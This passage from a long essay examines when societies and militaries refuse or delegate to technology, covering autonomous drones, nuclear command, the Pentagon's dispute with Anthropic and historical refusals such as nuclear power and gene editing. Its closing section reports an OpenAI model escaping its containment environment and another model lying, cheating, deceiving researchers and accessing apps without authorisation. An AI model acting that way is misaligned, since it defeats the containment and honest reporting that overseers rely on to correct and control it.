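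A navy that refuses to automate its defences is vulnerable to fast missiles whether or not the enemy uses AI, so a treaty against automated defences would not help a navy that still faced those missiles. People keep some control over an automated defence system because they decide when to switch it on and which area it defends. Since the system mostly fires at missiles, a correct shot usually kills nobody.

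### Drones in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, radio jamming gives both armies a reason to delegate. The operator of a small attack drone usually steers it by watching video from its camera. If the enemy jams the signal, often in the last few hundred metres, the drone misses. Software can solve this by steering the drone to a target the operator has selected on the screen, even if the connection fails.

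Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled test, and conditions vary along the front, but even a smaller improvement would be valuable. If a $500 drone hits 15% of the time and an extra $100 of software raises this to 75%, the average cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. An army that refused the software would need several times as many drones and operators to do the same damage.

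Far fewer drones choose their own targets than advertisements and headlines suggest.

| Type of drone | Who chooses the target? | How widely do armies use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guided through a fibre-optic cable | The operator | Widely, on both sides |
| Software steers the final approach | The operator | In regular use, but a small share of Ukraine's drones in 2024 |
| Searches an area and attacks what it finds | The software | Reports of a few cases |

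Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it made about 2 million drones of all kinds. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year, but the announcement doesn't show how many reached the front or worked there. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few instances but not rolled out widely. These activists want the weapons banned, so they have little reason to understate their spread.

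An army can also beat jamming without giving software more control by using fibre-optic drones. The drone unspools a thin cable as it flies, so there is no radio signal to jam and the operator sees clear video until the end. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Each drone also still needs an operator, which is a growing disadvantage if the enemy can launch hundreds at once with a few operators. So jamming alone doesn't force armies to let drones choose targets, but a shortage of operators might.

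### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that follows a target chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous.

The directive requires that these weapons let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. People who use the weapons must follow the law of war. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Defense, a weapon must also have worked reliably under realistic conditions, and its use of AI must fit the department's ethical principles. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them.

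The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the directive also leaves "appropriate levels" undefined. Defences against missiles and similar sudden attacks don't need the senior review if a person supervises them, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyberweapons. It permits sales abroad, and Human Rights Watch (2023) warned that the United States would lose exclusive control over the weapons once they were sold.

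The directive therefore sets checks on delegation but lets the Pentagon delegate when it thinks they have been met. The Pentagon wrote these rules for itself and can rewrite them without asking Congress. Rivals also can't verify that American officials are following the rules, so the rules give them little reason to hold back.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The 2024 statement was not a treaty and included no inspections, and Russia was not part of it.

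Leaders have selfish reasons to keep this promise. A president who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons gives up the most important decision a president can make. By contrast, when an army lets drones choose targets, junior operators lose that choice, but commanders still decide where to send the drones. So a leader may refuse to delegate a nuclear launch even if a rival does.

A mistake could also be fatal to the country that makes it. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automatic launch system with only a 0.1% chance of such a mistake each year would have about a 5% chance of starting an accidental nuclear war over 50 years.

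Speed is also less valuable here than in missile defence. A country with missile submarines can retaliate after an enemy has destroyed its bases on land, so it doesn't have to launch within minutes. Leaders who fear that a surprise attack would kill them have a stronger reason to delegate. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Its designers reportedly considered making it fully automatic but left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

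The 2024 statement allows a good deal of delegation. AI could still analyse the warning data and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have no way to check its advice. The president would then formally control the decision but have little basis for rejecting that advice.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. The latest attempt came in November 2026 at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. More than 100 states had been pushing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

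The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States. After talking all night, the delegates agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which may not be legally binding. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called this a "significant achievement". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

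The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without Russia and the United States. It might make the weapons less respectable, but its members would be promising to go without weapons that some of the strongest armies could still build. Many of the countries pushing for a treaty face no immediate threat of invasion, so they would risk less by signing. A treaty that required consensus would not leave members without weapons their rivals could build, but it would let the state that gains most from autonomous weapons veto the rules.

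### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, which may want to limit how it is used. In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on two such limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the company's AI system, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to help with offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

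That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's stated reasons were that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law hadn't anticipated.

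The Pentagon's main argument was that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty in its operations when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026).

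On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or might use a Korean War-era law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the supply-chain label to an American company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

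Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, and the courts disagreed. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges sided with the government.

| | California district court, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system | The risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product |
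| Anthropic's control over Claude | The two limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic couldn't change or shut down a model it had delivered | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
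| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful |

The two descriptions of Claude are largely compatible, because a company can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivery and still be unable to interfere with it afterwards. For example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Pentagon could also test each new model before using it. Sudden sabotage is therefore an unconvincing worry, but the Pentagon's objection to depending on a supplier that wants a say in how it fights remains.

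The Pentagon said in September that the designation still stood despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

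Anthropic's refusal could not make the Pentagon go without AI. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the other companies making such models accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's order. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Any other supplier that wants similar limits now has to consider that risk. If all the leading suppliers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace them.

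Competition with other states doesn't explain the size of the punishment. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and switching would have been enough to get AI without the limits. Hegseth and Trump wanted to establish that they were in command. The same desire to be in command may make leaders keep nuclear decisions away from AI, but here it made them reject limits on AI's use.

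### The race with China

American officials often argue that if the United States holds back on AI, China will pull ahead. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance expressed concern that if America paused and China didn't, Americans could end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

The argument against refusing alone is strongest for weapons that give a clear advantage in battle. If Chinese drones could keep working through jamming and American ones couldn't, the United States might lose a war over Taiwan. It would be reckless to accept that risk by relying on a Chinese promise that nobody could check.

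This argument is much weaker as a case against every limit on AI. Refusing to conduct mass surveillance of Americans would give the Chinese army no obvious advantage. Anthropic's other limit could matter more in a war, but a weapon that often picks the wrong target isn't much of an advantage either. China has required companies to pass a security review before offering many AI services to the public, and they have still built models that compete with American ones.

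People can also cite the race to support whatever policy they already prefer. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, complained that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic created uncertainty while American companies were competing with foreign ones, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 AI chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25% share. Supporters say such sales keep China dependent on American technology, but the decision is odd for a government that believes falling behind would be catastrophic.

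People can also misjudge a race in good faith. In the late 1950s, many American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. Soviet secrecy made the mistake easy, and Soviet leaders encouraged it by boasting.

Chinese leaders also have to guess what the United States will do, though people who make the race argument usually treat China's choices as fixed. Each government can truthfully cite the other's weapons as a reason to build its own. In the earlier example, a state facing a possible loss of 100 should delegate if it sees a 10% chance that its rival will, but refuse if inspections or better intelligence lower its estimate to 3%. A government that dislikes the race therefore has good reason to spend money on finding out what its rival is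 doing, as well as on keeping up.

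## When have societies turned down a profitable technology?

Competition does not always force a society to adopt a technology its neighbours use. Italy closed its last two nuclear power stations in 1990, while France went on to get about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italian voters blocked new reactors in 2011, and the country is unlikely to have one before 2035.

A society can decline to develop a technology, develop it but not deploy it, or give it up once people are using it. Giving it up is usually hardest, because by then people have arranged their work around the technology and may have lost the skills they used before.

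The research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), its researcher Jeffrey Heninger presents case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He looked for successful refusals, so his cases can't show how often refusal works, but they show what made it possible.

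### Nuclear power

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country shut all four of its plants. A government elected in 2008 wanted to build new ones and called the closures a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. AI Impacts converts this to about €1.8 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of Italy's economic output in 2008, though the government had a motive to choose a high figure. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected the government's plans for new plants.

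Italy could refuse nuclear power at home partly because its neighbours produced it. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries.

After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last in April 2023. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of the plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused $1.8 billion a year in climate damage. Air pollution from the fuels that replaced them caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents came to $0.2 billion.

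The United States never banned new nuclear reactors, but those begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. Heninger blames safety rules that kept getting stricter, sometimes while a plant was under construction. The only reactors started after 1978 that the country has completed are two in Georgia. Regulation is probably not the whole explanation, because high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity also discouraged power companies in those years.

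Heninger assumes that under better rules nuclear power could have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If nuclear power replaced coal for 20% of American electricity (about 800 million megawatt-hours a year), the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 deaths from air pollution. But natural gas has already replaced much of the coal, and switching from gas to nuclear would save almost nothing on electricity.

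He can't tell whether activists intended the rules to stop construction or whether regulators just had little reason to care about cost. The public blames regulators for accidents but rarely for plants that were never built.

The refusal also reinforced itself. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If costs fell by 20% each time the industry doubled the number of plants it had built, three doublings would cut them almost in half. An industry that stops building never gets those savings, so its product stays expensive and attracts few buyers.

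Italy and the United States are both now changing course. In September 2026, Italy's Senate gave final approval to a law that lets the government write rules for new reactors. The energy minister told senators that Italy could not "stand idly by" in the face of "strong international competition", according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). He also cited volatile energy prices and climate targets. Fear of accidents has faded too. In a June 2026 survey, about 55% of Italians supported new types of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. But the law doesn't authorise any reactors, and Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old ones.

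In the United States, some of the pressure comes from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how technology companies' demand for electricity for their data centres has revived interest in nuclear power, but warns that delays and cost overruns have ended earlier revivals. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the government is justifying higher nuclear risks by arguing that faster adoption of AI will give the country an edge over its adversaries. A refusal that survived decades of competition among power companies could therefore end because of competition over AI.

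### Geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Professional norms have done most to prevent geoengineering. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on it because the subject was taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, wrote about it, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists remained opposed, and government agencies rarely funded the research. Environmental groups helped stop two outdoor experiments that researchers tried to run between 2010 and 2023. Opponents say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, which is true partly because they have prevented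 experiments that could show whether it is.

Countries that refuse geoengineering also don't fall behind those that adopt it. If China cooled the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere, India would get cooler too, without paying anything. If the particles disrupted India's rainfall, India would have a reason to object but no reason to spray more.

The taboo has weakened further since AI Impacts studied it. Make Sunsets, a small American company, has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

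### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, which takes fewer people and about two months. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part in one. Researchers didn't run one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

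AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner, saving the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and the world four times as much. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. Preparation takes at least eight months, according to the same case study, so researchers who started in March would not have been ready until November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial.

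In the United States, ethics boards decide whether medical research on people can go ahead, and researchers can't appeal their decisions. Congress established the system in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board gets little credit if a trial it approved leads to a great discovery, but it may become infamous if volunteers die.

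Ethics boards have approved dozens of challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, for diseases other than Covid-19, including malaria and cholera. Medicine has therefore slowed the use of these trials but has not rejected them. Pfizer and Moderna both needed approval for their Covid-19 vaccine trials, so neither had to fear that the other would get ahead by ignoring the ethical objections to infecting volunteers.

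### Who would have kept the gains?

Rick Korzekwa summarises the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* His main reservation is that it's unclear who could have captured the value, so the incentive to pursue the technologies might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

Competition pressures a firm or state only through gains that its rivals can keep for themselves. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, which is at most 1% of the estimated benefit to the world. Replacing coal with nuclear power would prevent thousands of deaths, but a power company can't charge the people whose lives it saves.

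The vaccine makers are harder to judge. Heninger thinks either company could have made billions of dollars more in profit by finishing two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so finishing earlier might mostly have meant being paid earlier.

The three cases are therefore good evidence that societies can forgo enormous shared benefits, but weaker evidence that a firm can forgo a profit its competitors would take.

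### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. Nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The bans are easy to keep because cloning people has little benefit. As Heninger notes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, no army has cloned its best soldiers. An army that did so would have to wait about 18 years for the clones to grow up, and they might not want to join.

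The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke with the general refusal to edit human genes in ways that children could inherit. In November 2018, he announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. Scientists around the world condemned him. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that he spent three years in prison and that China changed its law.

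Other scientists didn't rush to follow him. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that his experiment is still the only publicly known case in which edited embryos led to births. Rules helped. A survey republished in Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found that 96 of 106 countries had policies relevant to editing embryos, eggs or sperm. His experiment also put no pressure on anyone else. Doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, so he had little to offer other parents, and no clinic lost patients to him. Smith and Hunt (2026) argue in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* that there is still no medical need for heritable editing.

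This could change if editing made children taller or cleverer. Parents might then edit their embryos because other parents had, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. A ban would also be harder to enforce if people kept quiet. The world learned about the gene-edited twins because He Jiankui wanted recognition. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not made them public.

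The refusal is already under pressure. In May 2025, three professional organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025), but some companies want to go ahead sooner. The American drug regulator can't review trials of embryo editing, so the startup Preventive is looking for a location abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Another startup, Origin Genomics, is testing its technology on cells in New York (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026).

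University scientists are also moving closer to starting pregnancies with edited embryos. By June 2026, a team at Columbia University had edited human embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. The researcher Alexis Komor said the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

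### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people in North America, have refused many common technologies for over a century. They judge each one mainly by whether it would weaken their community. For example, most Amish won't own a car, because cars let people live and work far apart, but they will pay a neighbour to drive them. Each church district, usually 20 to 40 families, has its own rules, which members discuss and reaffirm twice a year. The church may shun members who break the rules and don't repent.

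Around 1910, the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from the home, although some families already had one. Some members left the church, partly because of the ban. The church later allowed shared telephones in sheds.

Competition has affected the Amish too. In the late 1960s, dairies wanted farmers to store milk in refrigerated tanks and planned to stop collecting it in cans. The sociologist Donald Kraybill recounts in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* that the Lancaster church accepted the tanks but found a way to cool them without grid electricity. The dairies agreed not to collect milk on Sundays.

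The Amish give up a lot. Children leave school after the eighth grade, which rules out most professions. Farmers who work their fields with horses need more labour, though large families provide much of it cheaply. Many Amish have left farming for carpentry and other small businesses, and some customers pay extra for their work.

The Amish also rely on a society that refuses much less technology. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't force Amish children to attend high school, and Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, the national pension system. Amish patients use modern hospitals, and the American army protects the Amish even though they are pacifists.

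With these protections, the Amish have kept up their refusal. About 85% of their children join the church as adults, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years. A whole country couldn't easily copy them, because it would have to provide its own hospitals and army.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

| Refusal | Kind | What enforced it | What a defector gains | Does a defector hurt those who refuse? |
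|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Giving up | Referendums in Italy, government decision in Germany | Cheaper electricity, if plants are cheap to build | Slightly |
| New reactors in the United States | Not deploying | Licensing rules | Disputed | Slightly |
| Geoengineering | Not developing | Scientists' norms and lack of funding | A small share of the world's benefit | Mostly not |
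| Challenge trials | Not deploying, with exceptions | Ethics boards | Perhaps billions of dollars | Yes, but rivals faced similar boards |
| Human cloning | Not developing | Laws and norms | Very little | No |
| Gene-edited babies | Not deploying | Laws and norms | Little so far | Not yet |
| Amish limits on technology | Not deploying, and some giving up | Church discipline | A lot in some trades | Yes, in the market |

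Most of the refusals in the table lasted because anyone who broke the refusal would have gained little at the expense of those who kept it. Where the gains were larger, as with challenge trials, a rule covered the main competitors. Only the Amish kept refusing while competing openly with people who used the technology, and they accepted a lower income to do so.

Most of these cases fit Mechanize's claim that societies restrain a technology only when they have a good substitute. Italy had gas and imported electricity, vaccine makers had ordinary trials, and many parents at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested. The claim fits geoengineering less well, because nothing else would cool the planet as quickly.

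Delegation to AI often doesn't meet the condition that the private advantage be small, because a firm can keep most of what it saves by replacing staff. Korzekwa also expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

Violations are also harder to detect with AI. Nobody can run a nuclear power station in secret, but an employee can easily use AI despite being told not to, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did. Korzekwa points out that even a large data centre training an AI system may look the same as one updating a search engine. He also doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work for AI, because so many researchers have already built their careers on it.

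Regulators' incentives make AI easier to refuse, at least in fields such as medicine, where it may need official approval. A regulator there has more to fear from approving a harmful system than from delaying a useful one. But a firm doesn't need approval to use AI to write its advertising.

Heninger is more hopeful about stopping the development of more advanced AI. He points out that American regulation stopped almost all new reactors for decades without turning the country into a police state. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training leading models takes a lot of expensive hardware that governments could track. In a comment on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reader objected that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Politicians may therefore find AI's benefits harder to turn down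 than nuclear power's.

Korzekwa raises the possibility that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. If so, a ban as successful as the one on gene-edited babies would not be enough, because that ban had one defector.

Even a complete halt to development would leave people with the AI they already have. The only clear cases of societies giving up a technology they already used are nuclear power in Italy and Germany and telephones among the Amish. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, as another possible case but does not examine it. Countries phased out the chemicals under a 1987 treaty, and manufacturers developed substitutes.

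Italy and Germany also replaced their reactors with other power stations and imports, so nobody had to take over the reactors' work by hand. None of these cases shows a whole country taking work back from machines while its rivals kept using them.

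## What could keep refusal possible for AI?

A law that lets a rejected loan applicant demand a human decision gives permission to refuse AI, but doesn't ensure that the bank still employs anyone who can assess a loan. Laws, union contracts and backup rules each help meet some of the four tests of a real option to refuse: permission, affordability, fallback capacity and staying power. How much they help depends largely on whether they bind the relevant competitors.

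### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. Rejecting a loan or job application can count as such a decision. A company may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

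Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might have avoided it easily by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommended. Courts have made this harder. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Earlier that year, an appeal court in Amsterdam treated Uber's decisions to cut off several drivers as fully automated, because the company couldn't show that its staff had played more than a token part. In 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth about €10 a month, the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of automated decisions about them.

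The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new text moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The 2018 wording applies until the member states and Parliament agree on a new one.

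Article 22 helps with permission. It also helps with staying power, because a bank that pays human reviewers doesn't lose EU customers to an exempt competitor. But it does little for fallback capacity. Suppose a bank's AI rejects 10,000 applicants a month, 2% of them ask for human review, and each review takes 45 minutes. That is 150 hours a month, or about one full-time job. Today the bank can give the job to someone who spent 20 years approving loans. That person's successor may see only applications the AI has already rejected, with the score attached, and may never learn which applicants would have repaid. The successor could legally overrule the AI but would have little basis for doing so.

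### Oversight duties and bans

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring trained people. Those who oversee "high-risk" systems, such as ones that screen job applicants or assess credit, must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Still, an employee may be competent to check a system's work without being able to do that work alone.

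These duties don't apply yet. EU negotiators provisionally agreed to delay them on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. But until then, firms can reorganise their work around AI without planning for anyone to oversee it, and reversing that later will be expensive.

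The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and the European Commission announced that month that the ban had begun to apply. This is a joint refusal across the whole EU market, and one of the easier kinds to maintain, because lawful companies give up little by obeying and nobody has to preserve a skill to keep it going. Someone running a freely available model on a home computer can still break the ban, but that puts no pressure on anyone else to do the same.

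In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy to the public. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it suggests. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law helps with staying power, because no clinic in the state can undercut another by replacing its therapists with AI. It also helps with fallback capacity, because trainees still learn by treating clients.

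However, the law doesn't stop people from telling their problems to a general chatbot that its maker doesn't sell as therapy. A therapist loses as much income when a client leaves for a free chatbot as when one leaves for another clinic, so the law protects therapists better against competition from each other than against competition from AI companies.

### Writers and dockworkers

About 11,500 film and television writers in the United States went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the contract they won limits how studios can use AI. Studios can't order writers to use AI, the way Coinbase ordered its engineers to, but writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and they can't count that material as the original work to reduce a writer's pay or credit.

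The contract binds the major studios as a group, because they bargain through a single association. If Disney agrees to pay human writers, it needn't fear that Netflix will drop them. The studios also had their own reason to agree. The US Copyright Office had said that material created by AI alone can't be copyrighted, and a studio would struggle to profit from a film that anyone could copy.

The contract didn't settle whether AI companies could train on the writers' scripts, and in December 2024 the writers' union complained that the studios had done nothing to stop this training. The contract also didn't guarantee anyone work. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, mainly because of the strike and because studios were making fewer shows. The contract lasted only until 1 May 2026, so the writers needed a new agreement after three years in which AI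 had improved a lot.

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won stronger limits on automation. They went on strike for three days in October 2024, settled on a 61.5% pay rise over six years, and postponed negotiations on automation. In February 2025, nearly 99% of those voting approved a contract that lasts until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets employers add partly automated cranes only if they guarantee jobs alongside them. The contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so none of them can take another's cargo by removing its own crane drivers.

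Both groups had leverage because they could stop work that their employers couldn't quickly get done any other way. A studio can't film a script that nobody has written, and an importer can't easily send a ship full of bananas to another coast. Donald Trump also supported the dockworkers, saying in December 2024 that the money automation saved was nowhere near the harm it caused to workers. The dockworkers' employers may not have given up much, since the Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that automation had mixed effects on port performance.

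Few people whose work AI can do are in such a strong position. If customer-support staff strike, their employer may be able to replace them with AI that week. Workers therefore gain most by negotiating before a machine can do their jobs, as the New York typesetters found. The dockworkers' union is also trying to reach rivals outside its contract, and in November 2025 it met dockworkers from other countries in Lisbon to plan joint resistance to port automation.

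### Restraint by AI developers

AI companies can refuse in their own way, by not building or releasing a model. This gives hospitals, unions and governments more time to prepare, though it doesn't help a hospital read scans without AI.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but held it back to avoid starting a race. It released Claude after OpenAI had started the race. NDTV quotes Dario Amodei as saying that "probably the world gained a few months" and that the wait was very expensive. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost the lead in the consumer market.

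*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026 after one escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. The company launched GPT-6 Astra the month after the pause.

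OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI could wait because it already had a new model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers might not have wanted a model that lied to them, so holding it back may have done little harm to OpenAI's business.

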